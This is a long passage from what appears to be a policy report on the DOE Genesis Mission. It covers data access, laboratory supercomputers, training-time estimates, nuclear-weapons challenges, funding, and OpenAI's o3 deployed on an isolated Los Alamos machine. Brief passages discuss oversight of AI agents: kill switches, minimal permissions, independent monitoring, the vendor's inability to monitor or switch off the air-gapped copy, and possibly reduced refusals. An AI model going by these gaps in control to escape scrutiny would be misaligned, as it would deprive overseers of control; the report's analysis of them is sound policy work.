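Taxpayers have paid for decades of experiments at the laboratories, and the Platform is meant to use the results. Myshatyn's slides, *Genesis Mission* (2026), describe an "intelligence layer" trained on the laboratories' "singular scientific datasets". If companies supply that layer, they could turn public data into products that the public then has to buy. The executive order requires partnerships to "maximize public benefit" but does not define the phrase.

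Google's history supports both sides of this dispute. Brookhaven National Laboratory started the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank. The Institute for Progress's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* cites the data bank as an example of DOE's long record of providing data for the public good. Kohli and Lue call Brookhaven's work crucial to AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind put AlphaFold's predictions in a free database, which more than three million scientists have used, but in 2024 it limited AlphaFold 3's weights to non-commercial use.

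The Protein Data Bank is open to everyone, so the comparison is less reassuring than it looks. Google's competitors and university researchers could train on the same structures, and several groups built rival models. Under Genesis, a company might work with data that its competitors can't see. A good test of public benefit is therefore whether others can get the same data on similar terms, and how soon.

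The project terms do reasonably well on this test. Teams that build models must make them available to scientists through the American Science Cloud, and data behind published results should be public when the paper appears. One version of the bridge agreement also requires the partners to release their data and model weights under an open-source licence. However, the partners can choose a version that lets them keep new material confidential for five years, and a model that becomes public after that long may have little value left. Another optional term lets the company distribute the project's models in the United States, while DOE and the laboratory must wait two years before sharing non-public material outside the government.

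On its *Genesis Mission* website, the Department of Energy promises to open "parts" of the Platform to qualified researchers, innovators and companies, without specifying which parts or who qualifies. In December the department said that Genesis products would be "architecture-agnostic", which Power Magazine takes as a sign that the department wants to avoid depending on one supplier. That would help keep prices down but wouldn't affect who may use the data.

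The accusation that AI companies gain privately from public data describes a plausible risk, but so far it has not been established. The project terms prohibit the most blatant form, which is copying a laboratory's archive into a company's training data. But the largest developers also deal with the laboratories through subscriptions, donated credits and direct installations, and the project templates do not set the terms for those.

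### Which agreements are public

The public can read DOE's rules and templates but very little of what companies have signed.

| Document | What is public |
|---|---|
| The 24 memoranda of December 2025 | The signatories' names and some companies' descriptions, but no texts found |
| The March 2026 funding call | Full text |
| Terms for funded projects | Sample agreements |
| Signed project agreements | None found |
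| Pledges to the consortium | The total, and some companies' own figures |

DOE itself may not see every term. Teams must send it a copy of their signed project agreement, but DOE's template lets them black out business-sensitive passages that officials don't need to check compliance. Some of that confidentiality is reasonable, since a project agreement can reveal a company's technical plans. But the memoranda should contain few trade secrets if they resemble the one OpenAI describes, which leaves project details to later agreements. DOE could remove any sensitive lines and publish all 24 with little harm to the companies.

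## The supercomputers, and whether the laboratories could train a frontier model

Companies also supply the computers that Genesis depends on. DOE announced nine new supercomputers in one week of October 2025, about a month before the executive order, as McKenzie reported. They are for the laboratories at Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and Argonne, which is outside Chicago. Three of the Argonne machines are for running finished models and for staff training. The table lists the other six, with the number of graphics processing units (GPUs) in each, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI.

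| Machine | Laboratory | Chips | Suppliers | Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 AMD MI355X | AMD, HPE, Oracle | Lease, with AMD sharing the cost | Running |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X, no count found | HPE, AMD | Purchase after a competition | Due in 2028 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | NVIDIA, Oracle | Shared investment | No sign that it is running |
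| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | NVIDIA, Oracle | Shared investment | Planned, no date found |
| Mission | Los Alamos (classified work) | NVIDIA Vera Rubin, no count found | HPE, NVIDIA | Built for NNSA | Due in 2027–28 |
| Vision | Los Alamos (open research) | NVIDIA Vera Rubin, no count found | HPE, NVIDIA | Built for NNSA | Due in 2027–28 |

Lux is the only Genesis supercomputer known to be working. Its laboratory first promised it for early 2026, then for July. It entered the world ranking of supercomputers on 16 November, and four days later *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that the first Genesis machine was live.

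Equinox appears to be late. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* gave its delivery date as the first half of 2026, but Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems*, an undated web page, describes both Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages". Lockwood found it unclear who was paying for Solstice or where it would go, but Argonne plans to put both machines on its own campus.

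Los Alamos expected its first server with the new NVIDIA processor in the summer of 2026, for testing, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

### Machines that companies share

DOE usually buys a large supercomputer through a competition, and it chose Discovery that way. Lux is a partnership in which AMD invests alongside DOE, and it is the first example of what Wright calls a "commonsense approach to computing partnerships" in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers*. Tourassi, who runs computing at Oak Ridge, said in GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026) that the laboratory leases Lux, operates it, and provides the data, space, power and cooling.

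AMD gets computing time in return. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility measures that time in node-hours, and each node has eight GPUs. Lux supplies 3.5 million node-hours a year. Half go to Genesis, and the other half are for paid use by companies and public bodies. AMD uses some of the paid half for development and testing, and can bring in its own partners. An outside partner has to buy at least 175,000 node-hours (5% of the annual supply) every six months, and can keep its work proprietary.

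A year has 8,760 hours, so 3.5 million node-hours equals about 400 nodes running continuously for a year. The Genesis half is 200 nodes, or 1,600 chips, so on average the mission can use about 40% of the machine that DOE presents as its first big addition for Genesis.

The main argument for sharing is speed. Lux entered the world ranking about a year after it was announced, while Discovery, which DOE announced on the same day, is not due until 2028. Leasing also makes some sense when a chip can fall behind within a couple of years. But the comparison overstates the new approach's speed advantage, because Lux uses chips that were already on sale and Discovery depends on chips that AMD had not yet released. Equinox would be a better test, and so far it doesn't support the argument for sharing.

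The terms at Argonne are even less clear. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* promises "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry" but does not give the split. If the split matched the one on Lux, scientists would get the equivalent of 50,000 of Solstice's 100,000 chips. Oracle also agreed to give DOE immediate access to its existing computers, which may be the most useful part of the deal until the new machines are finished.

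McKenzie noted that the October announcements did not say how much the companies were paying. For the two Oak Ridge machines, DOE gave only a combined figure of more than $1 billion in public and private money. Without the breakdown, outsiders can't judge whether half of Lux is a good return on taxpayers' money.

### Private data centres on DOE land

DOE also offers companies land. In 2025 it listed 16 federal sites where they might build data centres. One was a former uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, in southern Ohio, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. In March 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* set out a plan for SB Energy, part of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, to build a 10-gigawatt data centre there, along with 10 gigawatts of new power generation, nearly all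 of it from natural gas.

OpenAI agreed in August to lease the campus. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives its size as 10 gigawatts, while *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data center in US* (Digital Journal, 2026) says it could eventually reach 8. Another former enrichment site, at Paducah in Kentucky, is to get a $100 billion campus (Tamborrino, 2026, *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*).

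Neither place is a national laboratory. At Portsmouth DOE is the landlord, and a lease does not by itself give government scientists computing time or let officials see what the tenant trains. If SB Energy builds anything close to what it plans, most of the frontier AI on DOE land will be in a private data centre that has little to do with the laboratories.

### How long a training run would take

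Whether a laboratory could train a frontier model itself depends first on arithmetic:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

The last term is there because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. A well-run job might achieve 40%.

A chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. Physics simulations usually need 64-bit numbers, and the standard ranking of supercomputers tests machines on those. AI training works with 16 or even 8 bits. Each chip in Lux can do 78 trillion operations a second at 64 bits and 5,000 trillion at 8 bits, so a machine that ranks only 14th in the world can still be strong for AI. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* points out that NVIDIA's figures for the Argonne machines are not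 comparable with those for older supercomputers because of this difference in precision.

Suppliers also quote speeds for the most favorable conditions. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Supercomputing Resources* gives 72 petaflops for a node of eight Blackwell chips, or 9×10^15 operations a second for each chip. That figure is for 8-bit numbers and assumes the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. In ordinary 16-bit training, the chip runs at about a quarter of that speed, or 2.25×10^15 operations a second, and its fastest versions reach about 2.5×10^15.

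Venado, the Los Alamos computer that runs OpenAI's models, has 2,560 NVIDIA chips of an older generation, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilization, they do about 10^18 useful operations a second in total. A model that needs 5×10^26 operations would take Venado roughly 15 years to train. Solstice, with 100,000 chips each capable of 2.5×10^15 operations a second, would do 10^20 useful operations a second at the same utilization and finish in 58 days.

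However, 5×10^26 is a figure for 2025. Developers rarely publish the number, but the research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about that many operations. Epoch also found that the largest training runs had been growing four- or fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the biggest models of 2026 used about 2×10^27 operations, though this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

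The table applies both figures to several machines, including El Capitan, the weapons simulation computer at Livermore, which was the fastest US machine in TOP500's June ranking (*Highlights*, 2026). The last row is a private campus in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses. Its builders designed it for about 400,000 Blackwell chips and planned to finish it in 2026.

| Machine | Chips | Operations per second per chip | Time for 5×10^26 (2025) | Time for 2×10^27 (2026 estimate) |
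|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | 2,560 | 10^15 | 15 years | 62 years |
| Lux | 4,000 | 2.5×10^15 | 4 years | 16 years |
| Equinox | 10,000 | 2.5×10^15 | 19 months | 6 years |
| El Capitan | About 44,000 | 10^15 | 11 months | 3.6 years |
| Solstice | 100,000 | 2.5×10^15 | 58 days | 7.6 months |
| Abilene, as designed | 400,000 | 2.5×10^15 | 2 weeks | 58 days |

Training with 8-bit numbers could cut these times by up to half, but most other corrections would make them longer. The times in the table are for machines running nothing but the training job, whereas Genesis has only half the time on Lux, and El Capitan is needed for warhead simulations. Developers also use a great deal of computing on experiments before the final run.

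The El Capitan row is perhaps the most surprising. The government already owns a computer that could, on paper, have trained a model on the scale of Grok 4 in under a year if NNSA had stopped most of its weapons simulations. NNSA seems very unlikely to have agreed to that, and the model would have been well behind the best commercial models by the time training finished.

Solstice would have a milder version of the same problem. It could train a 2026-scale model in under eight months, but if the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would more than double in that time. Better training methods could make up some of the difference, though the companies would have those methods too.

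### The gap with private clusters

Lux, Equinox and Solstice would have about 114,000 chips in total, but only the 4,000 or so in Lux are known to be running. xAI says it trained Grok 4 on a cluster of about 200,000 chips in Memphis, though most were an older type. At its designed size, Abilene would have four times as many chips as Solstice and a hundred times as many as Lux.

The Ohio campus would widen the gap much further. Abilene is planned to have 1.2 gigawatts for its 400,000 chips. At that ratio, even the lower figure of 8 gigawatts would power about 2.7 million chips, or 27 machines the size of Solstice. Newer chips draw more power and do more work, so the campus would probably have fewer chips than this but more computing power.

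Discovery, Mission and Vision will narrow the gap somewhat, but it's impossible to say by how much without chip counts. DOE doesn't seem to be trying to close it. In May 2026 Wright said the government would neither design nor build the largest new machines, according to GovCIO Media.

### Running, adapting and training models

Training a frontier model takes far more computing than using AI in any other way, such as running a finished model. Argonne's Minerva, one of the three smaller systems from the October announcements, has just 64 Blackwell chips. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility designed it to support a service that gives researchers access to hundreds of existing models.

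Fine-tuning a finished model on a laboratory's own data also takes little computing. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, or piece of text, so fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 10 billion tokens would take 6×10^21 operations. All of Lux, running at 40% of its full speed, could do that in about 25 minutes. Real projects repeat the process many times and run less smoothly, but a lack of computing power is unlikely to stop a laboratory from fine-tuning. A more common obstacle is getting the weights, which the leading American developers mostly do not share.

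The laboratories also train specialised scientific models from scratch, like the physics model at Brookhaven. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI-driven projects for national scientific challenges* lists nine Genesis projects that it leads, including a "foundation model factory". Specialised models can be excellent at one kind of problem without being able to write a program or summarise a paper. As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that any laboratory has trained a general-purpose model that comes close to the companies' best. The laboratories' work with frontier models is mostly running what the companies provide.

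Argonne expects scientists to use its Equinox and Solstice supercomputers to "develop and train new frontier models and reasoning models for open science". Solstice could probably train a frontier model if it is built as announced and DOE gives one project most of its capacity for months. Equinox alone would take too long to be useful.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, a pitch for federal investment, proposes using weapons test data to "build frontier-class AI models for defense and research". The data from about a thousand US nuclear tests is irreplaceable, but a model can't learn to write or reason in general from it, because that requires training on trillions of words. It is more plausible to adapt a general-purpose model to the test data on a classified machine.

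There is still a reasonable case for training a large model inside the government. A laboratory that adapts a company's model depends on the company for a licence and for new versions. If it trained its own, it could keep the model for as long as it liked, inspect the training data and run the model on classified computers without asking anyone. For many scientific uses, a model a year or two behind the frontier might be good enough. DOE would have to decide whether that independence was worth tying up its largest computer for months, and again each time the model fell too far behind.

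## The projects, the money and the share that goes to weapons work

DOE has organised Genesis research around 26 challenges, which it published in February 2026. Eighteen are civilian and eight belong to NNSA. Officials' totals for the programme range from under $300 million to more than $5 billion because they count different things, and none gives a separate figure for weapons work.

### The civilian challenges

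The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* gives each challenge a page, with the problem, a proposed use of AI and the reasons DOE should take it on. Five of the civilian challenges concern energy and water, six concern industry, from critical minerals to microchips, and six concern basic science and its tools, such as quantum computing and particle accelerators. The remaining one is cleaning up nuclear waste.

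Only some of the projects have numerical targets. DOE wants AI to help it deploy nuclear reactors at least twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. For the electricity grid, it wants decisions made 20 to 100 times faster and an improvement of at least 10% in cost and reliability. On its clean-up page, DOE describes about 90 million gallons of highly radioactive waste and an estimated liability of $540 billion, but promises only a "significant" reduction. The clean-up project also relies on Equinox, the Argonne supercomputer that seems to be running late.

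Much of this research agenda is older than Genesis. Slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trace the list of challenges to 134 proposals that DOE offices submitted in late 2024, when Biden was still president. Reviewers chose 33, nine of them from NNSA, and merged those into 26. According to the slides, an AI agent helped compile this history, so the early counts may be inaccurate. But the Institute for Progress (IFP) found that the challenges draw largely on projects already under way at the laboratories.

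IFP argues that 26 is too many, and that DOE should pick a handful with results it can measure and explain to Congress. That would be better management, but it would be politically harder because a shorter list would favour some laboratories over others, and each has defenders in Congress.

### The nuclear security challenges

Seven challenges are on nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Three of them are about threats from other countries or groups.

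One concerns the detection of nuclear and radiological incidents. NNSA's Nuclear Emergency Support Teams, which respond to them, still review much of their data by hand. DOE wants a system that combines radiation sensors, simulations and intelligence reports, keeps learning as data arrive, and cuts the time between detection and response from days to hours. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, told Scientific American that many people wrongly treat AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth". His warning applies particularly to judging a possible attack. DOE asks for human approval and estimates of uncertainty, but a person with only hours to decide may not have time to check the system's conclusions.

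Nuclear forensics identifies where nuclear material came from after a seizure or an explosion. The planned system would compare a sample's appearance, structure and radiation with libraries of known materials to infer its likely origin. DOE says fast attribution deters attacks because an attacker can expect "decisive American retribution". Because retaliation would depend on the attribution, a confident wrong answer would be far more dangerous than a slow one.

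For nonproliferation, models would search satellite images, sensor readings, public information and government records for signs that someone is diverting nuclear material. They would prepare evidence for analysts, with a confidence score. Analysts should usually have more time to check this evidence than they would in an emergency.

The other four challenges on the magazine's list are about the US arsenal.

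NNSA holds more than eighty years of records on nuclear science and weapons tests, many of them on paper or film. AI would read the documents and reconstruct three-dimensional shapes from drawings, so that scientists could use old designs in new simulations and link them to test results. Any plan to train or adapt a model on the test data depends on this work. DOE says the work will also "enhance transparency and accountability", but much of the archive is classified, so people with security clearances would get most of the benefit.

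Another challenge is to automate experiments. Weapons scientists compete for time at a few facilities, such as a Los Alamos site where giant X-ray machines film mock weapon materials as they implode. DOE wants agents to schedule experiments, steer them as they run and combine the measurements with simulations, so that each test produces more data and NNSA needs fewer tests. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory slides include recommendations from a Genesis working meeting on agents, which put work with physical facilities in the highest of four risk levels. The recommendations call for a fixed protocol, minimal permissions, independent monitoring and a kill switch. It's hard to see how an agent could steer an experiment in real time while following a fixed protocol, except within narrow limits.

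The challenge on safety paperwork covers high-hazard nuclear facilities. Language models and agents would read the safety rules, draft safety analyses and plan the work. The aim is to cut planning and documentation time by more than half. DOE argues that existing policies are "no longer compatible with the urgency" of weapons production. It asks for audit logs and tests of the AI's output. But it sets a numerical target for speed and none for accidents or errors, even though a plausible but wrong safety analysis may be harder to notice than a late one.

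The last of the seven concerns the exchange between the laboratories that design weapons and the separate plants that produce them. DOE calls this exchange slow and inefficient. It wants a linked simulation of designs and factories so that designers can find out early whether a plant can make a part. The goal is to deliver "new weapons systems" in a fraction of the usual time and cost. This goes well beyond stockpile stewardship, which maintains existing warheads.

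Scientific American's count leaves out an eighth NNSA challenge, which DOE lists among the civilian ones. It concerns materials for "strategic deterrence" and includes AI agents that invent and test new ways to purify plutonium, cutting development from months to days. With it included, five of the 26 challenges are about the arsenal and three are about nuclear threats.

### How much of the money goes to weapons

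The number of challenges is a poor guide to spending. Six DOE offices issued the March 2026 funding call, and NNSA was not one of them, according to the Department of Energy. Of the call's 21 topics, 17 match civilian challenges and four cover shared needs such as updating old simulation code and securing AI systems. No topic matches any of the eight NNSA challenges or the one on buildings.

NNSA therefore has to pay for its challenges in some other way, although the Department of Energy's *Challenges Team Fact Sheet* (2026) describes joint teams with "shared governance". The 2025 tax and spending law is the best public clue to the split between civilian research and NNSA. IFP reports that the law gave $150 million to civilian AI research and $115 million, or 43% of the combined sum, to NNSA. This is only one source of money, so the share across the whole programme could be quite different.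 DOE could publish a total for the eight challenges without revealing anything about a weapon.

The weapons laboratories also do civilian work under Genesis. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of the projects DOE selected in July, in fields including fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). That is about 15% of the projects led by national laboratories. DOE's July announcement gives no figure for Livermore.

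Bahrad Sokhansanj, a former Livermore employee who co-wrote the legal commentary on the executive order, thinks the other challenges are closer to national security than they look. Much of the science is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. A particle accelerator, for example, can be used to study the universe, but also how particles behave inside a weapon. Sokhansanj told Scientific American that faster biology might also produce a guide to biological weapons, and suggested spending some Genesis money on countermeasures and cybersecurity. DOE's call includes a cybersecurity topic, but none of its 21 topics is devoted to countermeasures.

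Lin is less alarmed by AI in weapons research. "AI is just another way of doing computers," he told the magazine, and weapons designers have used computers for decades. He places the Genesis plans somewhere between using AI to check a policy memo's grammar and letting it launch missiles, which he says nobody is proposing. Rob Neely, who runs weapons simulation and computing at Livermore, sees a bigger change. In the lab's *Big Ideas Lab explores how the Genesis Mission aims to accelerate*, he calls Genesis "a new way of doing science", though one that won't necessarily replace the old way.

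Lin's view fits the models that speed up simulations, since scientists still choose the problem and can check the answer against a full calculation. It fits agents less well, because an agent that chooses which plutonium process to test next, or drafts a safety analysis, makes some of the judgements that weapons scientists used to make themselves.

### The awards

DOE received more than 5,000 proposals. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil described this as two and a half times the department's previous record. On 22 July DOE selected 278, or less than 6%. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Companies were the largest group of participants, with 157. Selection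 did not guarantee funding, because DOE still had to negotiate each award and could withdraw.

The largest project will receive $60 million over three years to speed up the building of nuclear facilities and cut their running costs. That is four times the maximum DOE had advertised for large teams. *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), an American Institute of Physics newsletter, reports that DOE was putting more than $250 million into the July awards. Excluding the nuclear project, that leaves an average of roughly $690,000 for each of the others, which is within the range for small teams. Most were therefore probably small-team grants, which the call named Phase I awards.

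On 8 October DOE added six Phase I projects and 12 Phase II projects, which are for large teams. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) puts the Phase II awards at $159 million in total, an average of about $13 million each. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin of its SPARC fusion device, so engineers can use the simulation to plan how to run the real machine. The University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold for training models, and Fermilab will use AI to design chips that survive radiation and extreme cold.

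DOE counts 297 projects in the first year, but the July and October announcements add up to 296, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Even if every remaining project received only the Phase I minimum of $500,000, the awards would total about $360 million, more than the original call offered. The three-year awards may draw partly on later budgets.

Phase I teams can apply for Phase II money, but the call set a deadline of 17 December 2026. Teams from the July round would have less than five months to produce evidence for a much larger award, and teams from the October round would have only ten weeks. Reviewers may have to judge many of these teams on plans and early results.

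### What the totals count

The $320 million figure covers DOE awards and the $5 billion figure covers promises from across the government, so the two don't conflict.

| Amount | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than $320 million | December 2025 | DOE awards for four initiatives that began building the Platform |
| $293.76 million | March 2026 | Money DOE offered to teams working on the challenges |
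| More than $5 billion | July 2026 | Commitments by about 15 federal agencies |
| $2.5 billion | November 2026 | Companies' commitments, including computing, model access and tokens |
| $467.8 million | November 2026 | Ceiling in a Senate draft for Genesis work at DOE in fiscal 2027 |

insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) lists the American Science Cloud among the initiatives in the December awards. The $320 million is therefore separate from the money for challenge teams, and together they come to about $614 million.

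DOE's awards are a small part of the $5 billion. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) mentions the total alongside the 278 projects, which could wrongly suggest that each receives about $18 million. According to AIP, the Pentagon told the July summit that it was on track to commit more than $200 million from fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion from fiscal 2027, while NASA expected to contribute over $100 million across several years. If the $5 billion includes those sums, about 30% of the federal money promised to this civilian-led programme would come from the Pentagon, though most of that share depends on a budget for 2027.

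The White House requested $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for a new DOE office for AI and quantum computing, which would support Genesis, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request, as Wilkinson reported. The Senate draft would provide less than half that amount, spread over three DOE offices. Congress has not yet agreed on a budget, so DOE is operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December.

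### Results and the promise to double productivity

Measured scientific results are scarce so far. The Department of Energy (DOE) marked Genesis's first anniversary with a web page about "building the capabilities, partnerships, and national community" the mission needs, but the page includes no measured discovery. The clearest published gain is still the faster microscope calibration that Google reported. Gil said in October that the Phase II teams had "already demonstrated what is possible", but DOE's announcement included no figures to support this.

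It is too early to call this a failure. DOE chose the first challenge teams only in July, and even the short projects last nine months. Their results should start to appear in 2027.

The larger promise is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which would require growth of about 7% a year. Productivity is output divided by input, and the output of science is hard to count. The number of published papers would be a poor measure, because language models make papers easier to write whether or not they contain anything new. Productivity can also rise because input falls. If a field lost a third of its budget and produced the same results, its productivity would rise by 50% without any additional discoveries.

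A convincing test would compare the time and money teams need to reach a verified result, with and without AI, in fields DOE had named in advance. The funding call was a step toward such a test because it required applicants to show an "AI Advantage", meaning a capability that traditional methods could not provide. In its slides, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also warns applicants against grand promises without numerical baselines. If DOE published the results against those baselines, it would have hundreds of comparisons, including the failures. Independent reviewers would need to check the baselines, since a team that sets its own can choose one that is easy to beat.

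### Whether Genesis took money from other research

Scientists worried from the start about the rest of DOE's research. When the department reorganised its offices in late 2025, the journalist Adrian Cho reported fears that the $8.2 billion-a-year Office of Science could be reduced to handling whatever was left over. One observer told Cho, "We can't abandon the rest of science."

The accusation became more specific in spring 2026. In *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI*, Almeida (2026) wrote that nuclear physicists had learned in March that their programme budgets would fall by about a third, even though Congress had kept the Office of Science's funding fairly steady. Almeida wrote that DOE had moved the money to AI. Granted AI's *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research* claims more narrowly that an 18% cut to grants, with a further 10% redirected to Genesis, left the money for renewing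 grants that expired that year about a third short. Both articles come from the same commercial blog, but they disagree about what fell by a third, and a shortfall in renewals is much smaller than a cut of a third to the whole budget.

The *DOE Office of High Energy & Nuclear Physics Report* (Stephenson, 2026) puts the nuclear physics budget for 2026 at $866 million, of which 23%, or about $199 million, is for research. Redirecting 10% of the research money would move about $20 million, which is a small sum for Genesis but could pay for many university grants.

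In November, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. He has also asked Congress for more research money and for a law to make Genesis permanent.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as diversion. A physicist who wins a Genesis award to apply AI to nuclear physics is still doing nuclear physics, so DOE can say the money stayed in the field, but a colleague whose ordinary grant ended will see the money as diverted. IFP found that most of the money for the Platform and the challenge teams came from DOE's regular appropriations, including funds for work the Office of Science already supported, or from the laboratories' discretionary research funds. Genesis has therefore almost certainly displaced some other research, but the evidence that it caused a cut of a third is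 weak. DOE could settle much of the dispute by publishing how much each research office contributed to Genesis and how many ordinary grants it renewed before and after.

For 2027, the administration proposed cutting the Office of Science by 13% while raising DOE's overall budget by 2%, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026). Earth and environmental modelling would lose 76% of its funding, and McKenzie reports that the remaining work would focus on AI and Genesis. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which supports much of the country's university research, would fall from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion, a cut more than 16 times the amount DOE offered to its challenge teams. In Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, Ramzanali, a technology policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, welcomed the Genesis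 awards but worried about them arriving alongside a cut of that size.

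## OpenAI's models on a classified computer at Los Alamos

Eight Genesis challenges belong to NNSA, but the best-documented use of a commercial model in the weapons laboratories began before the programme. In January 2025, ten months before the executive order, OpenAI agreed to put its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The company now describes that work as part of the groundwork for its role in Genesis.

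### From the agreement to the announcement

OpenAI and the laboratory announced the deal on 30 January 2025, ten days into Trump's second term. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI was presenting the deal as part of an effort to work with the new administration. The company would install o1 or another of its "o-series" reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before giving an answer. Microsoft would help, and researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share the model.

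Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) stated that Venado would move to a classified network. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) omits this. Most of the uses it lists are open science, such as treating disease and improving energy supply, and the nuclear work consists of reducing the risk of war and securing weapons and materials. For that work, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances.

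In May 2025, an OpenAI representative brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, with an armed escort, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 article by Joshua Keating, who had visited the laboratory that January. OpenAI had released o3 to the public a month before the delivery. The escort made sense because even a large model fits on a few storage drives that a thief could carry off.

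On 28 August 2025 the laboratory and NNSA announced that the model was running on the classified network. The two announcements are nearly identical, but Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) named o3, while NNSA (2025) mentioned only the o-series.

It isn't clear when Venado joined that network. Keating dates the move to August and writes that scientists first used the system for a wide range of research. But Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), dated 1 May, already quotes Mark Chadwick, who oversees simulation and computing, as saying "This move happened quickly". In August the laboratory dated the move to "earlier this year". The laboratory's dates probably deserve more weight, though both accounts could be partly right if staff disconnected the machine in the spring and opened it to weapons work only in August.

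If Keating is right, scientists could use o3 for open research for about its first three months on Venado. If the laboratory is right, OpenAI probably delivered the weights when Venado was already closed to open research or about to be, and most of that research took place without o3.

### How an isolated copy works

Los Alamos keeps the working copy of the model on computers that aren't connected to the internet. OpenAI presumably still owns the model and licenses it to the lab, but neither has published the contract, its price or its duration.

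Because the Los Alamos computer is isolated, questions typed there can't reach OpenAI's servers, so the company can't monitor them remotely for misuse as it usually does. Its cleared staff could in principle read records on site, but neither side has disclosed whether they do. It is also unclear how the promised review of use cases would work. OpenAI might approve broad categories of work in advance, or the laboratory might consult it on difficult cases. Either way, OpenAI can reject only the uses it hears about, and the public doesn't know whether it has rejected any.

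OpenAI also can't update the model over the internet or switch it off remotely. Someone has to bring each new version inside, as with the first, so the company has most of its leverage before delivery. In Anderson, Keating and Patja (2026), *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating*, a Lawfare podcast, Keating argues that AI companies, unlike traditional weapons manufacturers, have their own ideas about how customers should use their products. One of his examples is Elon Musk cutting the Ukrainian military's access to the Starlink satellite network over fears of nuclear escalation. OpenAI could not cut off access to the model on Venado in this way, although it could withhold the next one.

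Commercial models normally refuse detailed questions about nuclear weapon design, which would make them less useful to the lab's weapon designers. OpenAI may have supplied a version with fewer refusals, but it has not said so.

Scientists access the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses a chatbot, though officials did not let Keating try it. There is no public information on how users at Livermore and Sandia connect or what share of Venado's graphics chips the model occupies. Chips running the model aren't available to other users for simulations.

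Keating writes that the move gave the chatbot access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear data, and that records of past tests are now training data for AI. Access differs from training because a scientist can paste a secret document into a question without changing the model's weights, but further training would change them and could leave traces of the secrets in them. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has announced that anyone trained o3 on weapons data. If someone did, the legal status of the new weights would be a difficult question.

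Controlling access to classified files is complicated even when no model is trained on them. To read a file on a classified network, a person must have the right clearance and need the file for their job. Los Alamos had to enforce both requirements for Terrier, a separate chatbot that searches more than two million weapons documents. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026), an issue of its weapons magazine, describes how Terrier finds documents relevant to a question and answers from them. It lists checks on clearance and need-to-know among the obstacles the team overcame. The article doesn't name the language models behind Terrier or connect it to OpenAI. The laboratory also hasn't explained whether o3 can search classified files or works only with what a user types in.

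### What replaced o3

No successor to o3 on Venado appears to have been named publicly. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (July 2026) says only that the company had deployed "advanced reasoning models" there. By early December, a headline on Los Alamos National Laboratory's news page mentioned a year of partnership with OpenAI and increased use of "super intelligence models" on Venado. The plural suggests more than one model, but the August 2025 announcement also used the plural and named only o3.

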